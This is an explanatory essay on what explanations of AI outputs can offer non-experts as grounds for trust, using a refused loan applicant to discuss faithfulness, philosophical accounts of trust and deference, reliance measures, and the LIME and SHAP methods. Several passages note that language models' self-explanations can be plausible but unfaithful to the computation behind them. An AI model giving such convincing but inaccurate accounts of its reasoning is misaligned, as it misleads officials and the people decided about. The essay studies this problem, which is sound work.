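# What explanations of AI outputs can and cannot give non-experts as a basis for trust

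## What does it mean to explain an AI output to a non-expert?

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the attempt to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. A bank practises it when it refuses a loan because a computer model has scored the applicant as a bad risk, and then tells the applicant why. Courts, hospitals, employers and welfare offices also use AI outputs in decisions about people who cannot check those outputs, and they too offer explanations as a reason to accept the result. But the word "explanation" covers very different things. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) complain in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that researchers do not agree on what the field's basic terms mean or whom the field is for.

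Suppose a woman of 55 applies to a bank for a loan. The bank runs her details through a model that returns a risk score between 0 and 1, and it grants loans only for scores below 0.5. Her score is 0.62, so the bank refuses. The applicant is invented, but the set-up comes from *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts think EU data protection law requires of explanations. The study's model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers trained it on credit data from southern Germany and held back a fifth of the data for testing. It was right in 81.5% of the test cases.

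The applicant is the decision subject, the person an institution makes a decision about. The loan officer who sees the score and signs the refusal is the official, a term that also covers caseworkers, clinicians and judges. Both are non-experts because neither has the training to inspect or test the model. The officer may know lending thoroughly, but that knowledge does not help with inspecting or testing a random forest.

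### What each of them wants to know

The applicant probably starts by asking why she did not get the loan. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), which sorts people's needs by the questions they ask, separates "why not" questions (why this result and not the one I expected?) from "how to be that" questions (what would have to change for me to get the other result?). An answer to the second kind can give her recourse, meaning information on what she can change to get a better decision next time. If she thinks the refusal was wrong, she needs contestability, meaning information good enough to demand that somebody review it. Advice to cancel two credit cards might help her next application, but it gives her no grounds to challenge this refusal.

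In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which also uses a loan example, the loan officer instead wants to validate the model's recommendation for a particular applicant before approving or denying the loan. If he acts on the score, he is relying on it, whatever he privately thinks of the system. Accepting a wrong score is overreliance. He needs an explanation that helps him tell which scores to disregard.

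Members of the public never see the file. Their questions are about the system across all applicants: how often it is wrong, whether the bank should use it at all, and whether it is less likely to recommend a loan to someone from a minority. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, think any adequate explanation should let people answer that last question. Explanations of how a system works in general are called global, and explanations of a single case are called local. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, points out that the two can diverge. For example, income may carry half the weight across all cases while credit history determines the outcome of a particular case.

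Because needs differ this much, Tomsett and colleagues proposed in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) that people should ask to whom a system is interpretable, rather than whether it is. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) takes up their example of a loan risk system. A bank teller who types in the application needs to know what kind of data the income and address fields take, and which output to pass on. The engineers need to know about the variables between input and output. Regulators and auditors, whom Tomsett and colleagues call "examiners", need enough information to determine whether the system complies with the law, and in practice they do much of the asking for it on the public's behalf.

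The bank that writes the explanation also has its own interests. *The explanation dialogues* acknowledges that bank and customer may be adversaries, but assumes for the study that the bank explains voluntarily and truthfully. A real applicant cannot know whether that assumption holds.

### The kinds of account

One option for the bank is to use a model simple enough to read directly. It could then write: "You have 11 risk points, including 4 for your open credit cards and 5 for a missed payment, and we refuse at 10." That sentence states the actual calculation, or part of it. The bank cannot get such a sentence from its random forest, so it would have to build a different model. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes a more elaborate readable model, which builds its prediction from several meaningful subscales. An online tool shows how the model reached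 its result, and the shorter summaries for individual decisions are consistent with the full model. Even a readable model requires some background from its reader. Górski, for example, classes logistic regression, a standard formula that weights the inputs and adds them up, as inherently understandable, but only to someone with a certain expertise.

If the lender keeps the random forest, it can produce a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method generates afterwards. Often the method fits a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Two forms matter most for non-experts, and Górski illustrates both with a 55-year-old applicant. A feature attribution states how much each input contributed to the output: "Your age contributed 40 per cent towards the refusal." A counterfactual explanation states how the inputs would have had to differ for the output to change: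 "Had you been 50 or younger, we would have approved the loan." She cannot become younger, so this gives her no recourse, though it may give her grounds for a complaint about age discrimination. A counterfactual limited to things she can do ("If you cancel two of your credit cards, we will approve the loan") gives her recourse but no grounds for that complaint.

Suppose the officer also pastes the application into a chatbot and asks for a recommendation with reasons. The chatbot replies, "I recommend refusal because the applicant's existing commitments are high for her income." This is a self-explanation, the reasons a language model states for its own output. It reads much like what a colleague would write, but the reasons are more output from the same model, and nobody has examined the computation that led to the recommendation.

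Finally, the bank can publish a transparency statement, which describes the system as a whole. Examples are a model card (a developer's fact sheet about a model) and an entry in a public register of algorithms. For this loan, the statement might read, "We use this model to estimate credit risk; we trained it on data from southern Germany, and it classified 81.5 per cent of test cases correctly." It contains nothing about the applicant, but it is the only one of these sample sentences that includes an error rate, which somebody deciding whether to trust the system would presumably want first.

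### Why the systems are opaque

Goodman and Flaxman borrow from the sociologist Jenna Burrell a list of three barriers to seeing how such a system works. One is that the bank, or the company that sold it the model, deliberately keeps the workings secret from the public. Another is a lack of technical literacy. Even if the code were disclosed, most people could not read it.

The remaining barrier is the model's scale. Burrell describes a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". The forest gets to 0.62 by combining the predictions of many trees, each of which sorts applicants by its own series of cut-offs, and no step corresponds to a reason that a loan officer would recognise. Engineers with full access face the same difficulty. Zednik explains that developers choose the type of model and the learning procedure, but the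 procedure sets the parameter values. Those values can interact in such complex ways that someone who knows all of them may still be unable to follow an input through to the output. People call such a system a black box.

Opacity also varies from person to person. Zednik starts from a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a system opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik reads these as the things the person could cite to explain the output, which may be parameter values for one person and features of the application for another. An engineer can therefore make a system transparent to other engineers without making it any less opaque to the applicant. Górski even holds that a bank's customer who had the source code, the weights and the training data would still have nothing to act on.

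### Explaining the output and justifying the decision

Suppose the bank correctly tells the applicant that her age tipped the score. She now knows how the refusal arose, but not whether it was right. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) distinguishes explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good and need not describe the process that actually led to it. Lawyers define the terms a little differently. In *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), an explanation identifies the main factors behind a decision, and a justification includes that explanation and adds why the decision is right and just. The bank could therefore justify the refusal without mentioning the model under Miller's definition, but not under the legal one.

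The distinction is older than machine learning's success. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, traces it to Kass and Finin's 1988 survey of explanation systems from the preceding two decades.

Górski thinks that consumers need justification above all. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that leads from one to the other, not a report of which neurons fired while she was deciding. Górski wants the same from a bank. For this loan, the bank might write, "The repayments would exceed the share of income that our lending rules allow." The applicant can check the figures and dispute the rule, which is more than she could do with a list of weights. But a bank whose model based its decision on her age could write the same sentence in good conscience, and it might even be true. An applicant who received only the justification would never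 learn that her age had affected the decision.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) divides justification into two parts. Epistemic justification concerns whether the model's output is reliable. Moral justification concerns fairness, legitimacy and the well-being of the people affected. It more or less presupposes reliability, since a model that makes haphazard errors will almost inevitably treat people unfairly. The paper also points out that ordinary decision subjects cannot reasonably be expected to assess reliability themselves, because this takes statistical and computational training, so developers and institutions have to demonstrate it. Applicants therefore depend on other people's evidence about reliability, the question that matters most for trust.

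### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can also be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what drove the output, and plausibility is how convincing it is to the reader. "Insufficient income" is a plausible reason for refusing a loan even if income made no difference to the score. A faithful explanation might cite an odd combination of postcode and loan purpose, and seem absurd to the bank's staff. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give the judge.

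Some explanation methods favour plausibility by design. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* suggests that a method could be trained on the notes of past loan officers, so that current officers get explanations in a familiar form and language. Jacovi and Goldberg write that when a text generator learns from human-written explanations in this way, plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. Language models raise the same worry. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that their self-explanations are "plausible by default" because of how developers train them.

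Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even a careful reader can't tell whether an explanation accurately describes how a model works, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as its supposed reasons. It highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they would make better decisions without learning anything true about how the system works.

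Both qualities come in degrees. An explanation of a complex model is an approximation that loses some information, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will ever find a strictly faithful one. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model or set of cases. Afroogh and colleagues similarly argue that if a simpler second model matched the original completely, the original would no longer be a black box and would need no separate explanation. Even when a model is called "inherently interpretable", meaning that people can supposedly read it directly, Jacovi and Goldberg hold that somebody has to test that claim.

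### How explanation became a route to trust

Early AI systems drew logical inferences from symbols that people could more or less read, and they could print a trace of their steps as the basis for an explanation. Machine learning worked better but left no such trace. DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, gives this history in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) as background to its call for research proposals that August. It wanted methods that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. It suggested that researchers could get deep neural networks to learn more explainable features, develop models with a more interpretable structure, or use post-hoc explanation, which means experimenting on any finished model from outside to infer an approximate, explainable one. The research ran from 2017 to 2021, and Afroogh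 and colleagues credit the programme with bringing post-hoc methods into the mainstream.

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) describes the user as an expert in the domain but not in AI. DARPA's examples were an intelligence analyst and a test operator of autonomous systems. In the loan case, this user is the loan officer, not the applicant. The same document specifies that an explanation need not persuade users that it is correct, but must give them an understandable rationale.

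The word "appropriately" in DARPA's aim distinguishes justified trust from mere deference. Justified trust rests on evidence of reliability and would weaken if the system were less reliable, whereas someone who merely defers would accept the output even if it or the system were worse. An officer who signs whatever the screen shows him is deferring, even if he has read many explanations.

In April 2016 the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Recital 71, part of its non-binding preamble, mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and includes among the applicant's safeguards a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) points out that Article 22, the binding provision on automated decisions, lacks those words. Goodman and Flaxman had nonetheless written in 2016 that the law would "effectively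 create" a right to explanation, and the phrase "right to explanation" remained in use.

The recital lists explanation alongside the right to challenge the decision, and that passage does not concern trust. The connection between explanation and trust came from a belief, shared by many researchers and stated plainly by Zednik, that people are less likely to trust machines whose workings they do not understand. On that view, the same techniques could serve both an official who needs to know when to believe a score and an applicant who may want to challenge it. A feature attribution made for the official could then also be sent to the applicant in a letter.

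## When is trust in an AI system justified rather than mere deference?

A bank that gives reasons for a credit score presumably hopes that the applicant will accept a refusal and that the loan officer will act on the score. Whether either of them should is a question about trust that philosophers studied long before anyone had to explain the output of a random forest.

### Trust and reliance

Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), notes that people can keep relying on others they no longer trust. Her example is a shop where somebody has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers may have to keep buying there, and they may count on the new security guards to deter poisoners, but this reliance is not trust. For Baier, trusting people means depending on their goodwill, accepting that they could do harm while expecting that they won't. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock,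 and if he had slept in one day they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

On Baier's account, the applicant cannot trust a random forest, just as she cannot trust an alarm clock, because it has no goodwill, but she can trust the bank. Some philosophers doubt that goodwill turns reliance into trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports the objections that people seem to trust strangers without presuming goodwill and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Most philosophers still hold that trust is reliance plus some extra factor.

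Researchers who study AI usually use a less demanding definition of trust. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help its user when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is observable behaviour, and it matches trust only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on a system explained about 18% of the variation in how far they followed its advice.

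In her 2002 Reith Lectures, excerpted in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues, in discussing opinion polls, that people's actions are poor evidence of either trust or mistrust when they cannot opt out. If every lender in town uses a scoring model, people's loan applications do not show that they trust such models.

### Well-placed trust

O'Neill also thinks institutions are wrong to aim for more trust. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* she calls this "a stupid aim" and gives the example of people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and gave him their savings. She thinks the proper aim is to trust the trustworthy but not the untrustworthy. This requires asking what one is trusting somebody to do, and judging whether that person is competent, honest and reliable in that respect. O'Neill would trust a certain schoolteacher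 to teach the reception class to read, for example, but not to drive the school minibus.

A credit model's competence and reliability depend on how often it is right, and for which applicants. Honesty applies to the people who publish its accuracy figures.

The distinction matters because an institution can benefit from misplaced trust. In the Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill remarks that trust benefits those who place it only if they place it well, though ill-placed trust can be quite valuable to people in the business of duping others. An explanation that made every applicant more trusting, whatever the quality of the model, would spare the bank some complaints but would not help the applicants whom the model had wrongly scored.

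### Relying on someone who knows more

People need not work everything out for themselves. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a layperson is the expert's inferior in the expert's own field, and that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". A patient who overrules her oncologist after an evening's reading is probably no more rational than one who takes the treatment. But Hardwig also called such reliance blind, which seems to leave the layperson with no rational basis for choosing one expert over another.

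Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), disputes that. The novice usually lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion, but may still have reasons of her own for thinking that the expert's are good. Goldman imagines a novice who hears two experts disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence that she might use:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- the agreement of other experts with one side
- third parties' appraisals of the two, including formal credentials
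- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's past record

Even *No Trespassing!*, a later critique of this approach, agrees that trying to settle the disputed question oneself is extremely unpromising. Goldman's list needs some adapting, because he was writing about rival human experts and a loan applicant faces a single model.

Of the evidence novices can use to judge experts, arguments carry over least well to AI systems. An explanation is the nearest thing an AI system has to an argument, and Goldman doubts that novices can assess most expert arguments directly, because they can neither check the premises nor judge how strongly those support the conclusion. Novices can sometimes judge indirectly: if one expert rebuts every point her opponent makes and the opponent never manages a rebuttal, that is some sign of greater expertise. But a loan officer reading an explanation on a screen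 sees no opposing expert and can judge only how the explanation is delivered. Language models routinely produce fluent reasons, and Goldman warns that quickness and smoothness are unreliable signs of expertise, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too.

Agreement helps only when the sources are at least partly independent. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand of them add nothing to his word, even if he is usually right, because they would have agreed with him had he been wrong. Even a follower who adopts only 40% of the guru's opinions adds no evidence by agreeing, if she is as likely to adopt his false opinions as his true ones. Two credit models trained on the same bank's records may well share mistakes, as may two answers from one chatbot, so agreement in either case deserves less weight than it seems to.

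Third-party appraisals transfer fairly well to AI. An auditor or regulator can examine a model as a medical board examines a doctor, provided the examiner does not simply repeat what the developer reported. Evidence about interests applies to the people around the model, since the model has no financial interests of its own. The company that sells it does, and the consultant who evaluates it may too. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of reports sponsored by drug companies.

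Goldman thinks that past records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice who can't answer a question can't check the expert's answer at the time, but Goldman replies that many questions become easy later. Hardly anyone in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day any passer-by will be able to look up and see. Loans work similarly, since a borrower eventually repays or defaults. But a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the bank learns little about its wrongful refusals, which are the errors that matter most to her. She also could not compile the record herself, and Goldman concedes that a novice will only occasionally know an expert's record.

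### Should an authority's word replace one's own reasons?

Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012), as Anne Baril's review describes it, gives a demanding answer to how far a person should follow an authority with a good record. According to its preemption thesis, the fact that an authority believes something is a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing" it, and is not just added to them. The reason is also independent of content, so if the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had the same reason to believe the opposite. I am justified in treating someone this way if I conscientiously judge that I will do better by believing what the authority believes than by trying to work the matter out myself. Zagzebski counts thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in this sense, so a sufficiently good credit model could presumably qualify.

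The main argument for preemption comes from the political philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose I know that an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do, but I still form my own opinion and then give the authority's view some extra weight. My error rate falls to the authority's in the cases where I end up agreeing with it, but stays as high as before in the cases where I still overrule it, so I get the full benefit only by deferring every time.

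Zagzebski describes an experiment in which subjects predict whether the next flash of light will be green or red, when 75% of flashes are green. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. Humans choose green in about 75% of the trials, so on average they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). A loan officer who occasionally overrides a good model on a hunch makes the same mistake as the humans in the experiment.

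Jennifer Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), thinks the preemption thesis is wrong. A member of a white supremacist group could conscientiously judge that her leaders' beliefs will survive her own reflection, because the group has shaped the beliefs she reflects with. Preemption would then make her racism rational. Lackey also argues that preemption leaves people unable to notice when a claim is absurd. Zagzebski replies that if your doctor told you to take 4,000 pills an hour, you would stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey answers that 4,000 pills sounds absurd only because of everything else you know, which preemption requires you to set aside. If you use that knowledge to judge the authority, you are weighing evidence after all.

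In response to Raz's argument, Lackey points out that following an authority except when its claim is highly doubtful is a better policy than deferring every time.

Suppose a clerk leaves a zero off the applicant's income and the model returns a very high risk score. The officer has her payslip on his desk. Strict preemption would require him to disregard it, even though it shows that the score is wrong. Lackey's objection seems decisive in cases like this, where the reader has information that the system lacks. Raz's argument still has force in other cases, because making exceptions improves the results only if the reader tends to doubt the outputs that are wrong. An officer who doubts scores at random will do worse than one who always accepts them.

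*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that preemption works especially badly when a person already shares the authority's belief, because she would have to replace her own reasons with the mere fact that the authority agrees. An officer who did that would have no reasons of her own left to give the applicant. Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) raises a new objection that also applies to modified versions of the thesis. Hexsel defends a narrower version, in which people may still rationally disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases, and denies that it leaves them vulnerable to predatory authorities.

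Lackey proposes treating experts as advisors, whose word is evidence to weigh along with everything else. An advisor has to be able to answer questions. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer purely because a competent colleague said so. The oncologist has not seen the scans and could not answer questions about them. Lackey thinks she should not have asserted the diagnosis, even though she knew it was true. An officer who can only report that the score was 0.62 is in much the same position, and this is probably the best philosophical argument for giving him an explanation.

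Lackey suggests that people who can't tell which expert is more reliable can still tell who is better at clarifying the issues or listening to their concerns. Relying on those qualities is risky with AI systems, because a developer can train a chatbot to be patient and clear without making its recommendations more accurate. Lackey insists that someone wholly unreliable is no expert, however well she explains, but novices have difficulty finding out who is unreliable.

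### What makes deference "mere"

If it can be rational to defer to an expert without thinking the question through, something else must be wrong with mere deference. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) locates the problem in what causes the trust. It defines a contract as what a person trusts a model to do, such as "classify applicants correctly" or "do not discriminate by race". A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. A person's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the trustworthiness could change the trust.

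Their example is a system with a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to build both better interfaces and better models. But if a user trusts the model because of the interface, her trust is unwarranted, since it would not change if the predictions got worse. This is true even if the model is excellent and never disappoints her, because her trust is then correct only by luck. For the same reason, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) separates appropriate trust from warranted trust and notes that the first does not guarantee the second.

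Jacovi and colleagues base an experiment on the definition. The researcher measures how much people trust a model, secretly damages or improves the model, then measures their trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

Trust in an AI system is mere deference if it would continue unchanged even if the system's outputs were unreliable. For example, two loan officers might both sign every refusal a model recommends without reading the files. The first does so because an independent auditor checks a sample of the model's scores each quarter and publishes the error rate, and he would stop if the rate rose. The second does so because each score comes with a list of reasons, though it would come with one even if the scores were random. Both officers behave the same way this quarter, but only the second merely defers. The first officer's trust in the system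 is justified, but he may still sign a wrong refusal, because a quarterly error rate doesn't let him tell which individual outputs are mistaken.

The case is harder if the bank invents the audit results. The first officer then has what looks like good evidence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia would allow that his trust may be justified, because trust can be rational even when its object is not trustworthy. Yet his trust would not weaken if the model got worse, since the published figures would not change. Nobody could blame him, but he is no better protected than his colleague. Protection depends on the whole chain from the model's performance to the person's attitude, including the parts that other people maintain.

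Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways that trust in a model can be warranted. Extrinsic trust is based on the model's results, as when people trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. For this trust to be warranted, the evaluation has to resemble the cases in which people will use the model. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing how the model reasons and finding that this matches one's idea of good reasoning. Explanations are supposed to supply intrinsic trust, but the user must understand the model's true reasoning and already have some idea of what sound reasoning on the task looks like. Anyone can see the problem with a text classifier that counts commas, but when a task needs complex expert knowledge, Jacovi and colleagues conclude that a layperson cannot gain intrinsic trust, however simple the model is.

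### A test for explanations

The second loan officer's list of reasons fails for a reason that applies generally. An explanation is evidence that an output is right only if it would look different when the output is wrong. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let *R* mean that the output is right, *W* that it is wrong, and *E* that the reader finds the explanation convincing. The rule gives

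$$P(R \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(E)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(W \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(E)}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes *P(E)* and leaves the odds form:

$$\frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(W \mid E)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(W)} \times \frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid W)}$$

A convincing explanation multiplies the odds that the output is right by the rate at which explanations convince when the output is right, divided by the rate at which they convince when it is wrong. If the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Goldman uses the same ratio to show that the agreement of a guru's followers adds no evidence that the guru is right.

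Take a system that is right 80% of the time, so that the odds are 4 to 1 before anyone reads anything. Suppose its explanations convince readers in 90% of right cases and also in 90% of wrong ones. The ratio is 0.9/0.9, the odds remain 4 to 1, and a reader with a convincing explanation in hand should still be 80% confident. Now suppose the explanations convince in 90% of right cases but only 30% of wrong ones. A convincing explanation multiplies the odds by three, to 12 to 1, or about 92%. An unconvincing one multiplies them by 0.1/0.7, which brings them down to about 0.57 to 1, or 36%. The same sums in counts, for 100 outputs:

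| Explanations | Reader's reaction | Right outputs | Wrong outputs | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convince equally often | Convinced | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| Convince equally often | Not convinced | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Convince less often when wrong | Convinced | 72 | 6 | 92% |
| Convince less often when wrong | Not convinced | 8 | 14 | 36% |

The useful explanations help separate right outputs from wrong ones, but they don't make the system more accurate. It still gets 20 of the 100 outputs wrong. A loan officer could accept the 78 convincing cases, 6 of them wrong, and spend his time on the other 22, most of which are errors. With the useless explanations, he finds 90 of the 100 cases convincing and probably feels well informed, but the 10 he sets aside are no more likely to be wrong than the rest.

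Jacovi and colleagues give an example in which a model's usefulness depends entirely on sorting its cases. The model is right only half the time, no better than chance, but an explanation shows that it does better on some kinds of case than on others. Suppose it is right for 80% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed applicants, and the two groups are equally large. Someone who knows this can make good use of the model, even though its overall accuracy made it look worthless.

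The test does not measure faithfulness. An accurate account of how a model works can fail because it looks just as sensible when the model is wrong, while Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights would pass. The test also does not measure whether an explanation gives an applicant grounds for a complaint.

A reader cannot work out the 90% and the 30% from a single explanation, because she cannot tell how convincing she would have found the explanation of a wrong output. To estimate them, somebody has to show people explanations for many outputs already known to be right or wrong, and count how often the explanations in each group convince them.

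### Measuring appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues (2023) define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. They introduced two measures of it that researchers often use. Participants answer a question alone, see the AI's advice, then answer again. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas.

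The two figures need to be read together. Someone who always adopts the advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Suppose a loan officer disagrees with the model in 60 yes-or-no cases, and the model is right in 40 of them. He switches to the model's answer in 24 of those 40, so his relative AI reliance is 60%. He keeps his own answer in 8 of the 20 cases where he was right, so his relative self-reliance is 40%. He switched 60% of the time whether the model was right or wrong, so he cannot tell right advice from wrong. Anyone who switches at the same rate in both situations has scores that add up to 100%, and only a higher total shows an ability to tell them apart. If he had kept his answer in 16 of the 20 cases, he would have switched at three times the rate when the model was right as when it was wrong,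 the same ratio as for the useful explanations above.

His own knowledge of lending might explain that ratio, so an experiment on explanations has to compare people who see them with people who don't. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for instance, found that the effect of explanations on whether people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

An older approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, uses only the AI's advice and the person's final decision. It counts a person as overrelying whenever she ends up wrong along with the AI, even if she had reached the same wrong answer before seeing the advice. Asking people for an answer before they see the advice avoids this, and 20 of the 22 experiments in their review work in two or more steps. But an official who sees the score as soon as he opens the file never forms a first answer.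 The newer measures also leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, so they don't capture the benefit of an explanation that helps a loan officer notice a mistake he and the model both made.

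## How are a model's decisions explained afterwards, and are the explanations accurate?

If the bank keeps its random forest, the reasons in its letter can be no more accurate than the post-hoc method that produces them. Among these methods, researchers have studied LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search especially closely. In each, a program feeds the model altered versions of the application and records how the score changes.

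### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It exploits the fact that a short stretch of a curve looks almost straight. No short formula describes how the forest treats every applicant, but one might describe how it treats people very similar to the 55-year-old woman who was refused. For her application, the program would do the following:

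1. Invent several thousand applicants by altering her details at random.
2. Run each of them through the forest and record the score.
3. Give each invented applicant a weight, which is larger the more that applicant resembles her.
4. Fit a simple formula, using only a few inputs, that reproduces the recorded scores as closely as possible, especially for the applicants with large weights.
5. Report the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

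In symbols, the program looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the forest, *x* is the real applicant and each *z* is an invented one. The squared term measures how far the simple model's score is from the forest's, π weights each invented applicant by similarity to the real one, and Ω penalizes complexity, for example by ruling out formulas with more than ten inputs.

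The similarity weight is exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the invented applicant's distance from the real one and σ is a width that the analyst picks. An invented applicant at distance 2 gets about 2% of the full weight if the width is 1, and about 37% if the width is 2. Two competent analysts who pick different widths can therefore get different coefficients for the same refusal.

Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the applicant, there may be no faithful formula of this kind. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the invented applicants and showing users the result.

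### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that divides the whole difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output among the inputs. It does this using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory.

Suppose a small model uses only income and debt to predict an applicant's probability of approval. If neither input is known, the best guess is the average prediction over all applicants, say 0.50. If only the applicant's income is known, the average is 0.40, and if only her debt is known, it is 0.45. With both known, the model returns 0.20. The explanation has to account for the fall of 0.30 from the overall average.

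How much of that fall belongs to income depends on which input becomes known first, so the method averages over both orders:

| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 |
| Debt, then income | 0.20 − 0.45 = −0.25 | 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05 |
| Average | −0.175 | −0.125 |

The averages add up to −0.30, as they should. The bank could write that income accounts for 58% of the shortfall and debt for 42%. But her income alone lowers the probability by only 0.10, and her debt alone by only 0.05. The remaining 0.15 comes from having both at once, and the method splits it evenly between them. The applicant could not tell this from the percentages.

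For any number of inputs, the share of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the full set of inputs, *S* is any subset without *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the average output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With twenty inputs there are more than a million subsets, so programs usually estimate the sum from a sample.

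Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive attribution method, the one based on Shapley values, satisfies three conditions together. The shares it gives the inputs must add up exactly to the output, an absent input must get no share, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input matters more. LIME, with its usual settings, does not satisfy all three.

The proof does not determine which people the averages should cover. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, stresses that attributions are relative to a chosen reference group. In a linear model with independent inputs, each share is the input's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. Suppose the score rises by 0.01 for every £1,000 of income and falls by 0.01 for every £1,000 of debt, and the applicant earns £30,000 and owes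 £20,000. If all applicants average £40,000 of income and £15,000 of debt, income gets −0.10 and debt −0.05. If applicants from her town average £34,000 and £8,000, income gets −0.04 and debt −0.12. The model and her application are the same in both cases and neither answer is false, but the main reason for her low score has changed from income to debt.

Programs also need a way to treat an applicant's debt as unknown. Usually they keep the applicant's income and substitute other people's debts, as if income and debt were unrelated. When inputs are related, the program ends up running the model on people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of employment.

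The survey also warns that attributions can be read as causes only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. In the two-input example, debt's share of −0.125 does not mean that paying off the debt would raise the probability by 0.125. If the bank approves at 0.50, replacing only her debt with a typical applicant's would leave her at about 0.40, and replacing only her income would leave her at 0.45, so she needs to change both. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) cites findings that reason codes, the short lists of main factors that lenders put in refusal letters, often name features that could not alter the decision if they changed.

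### Counterfactual search

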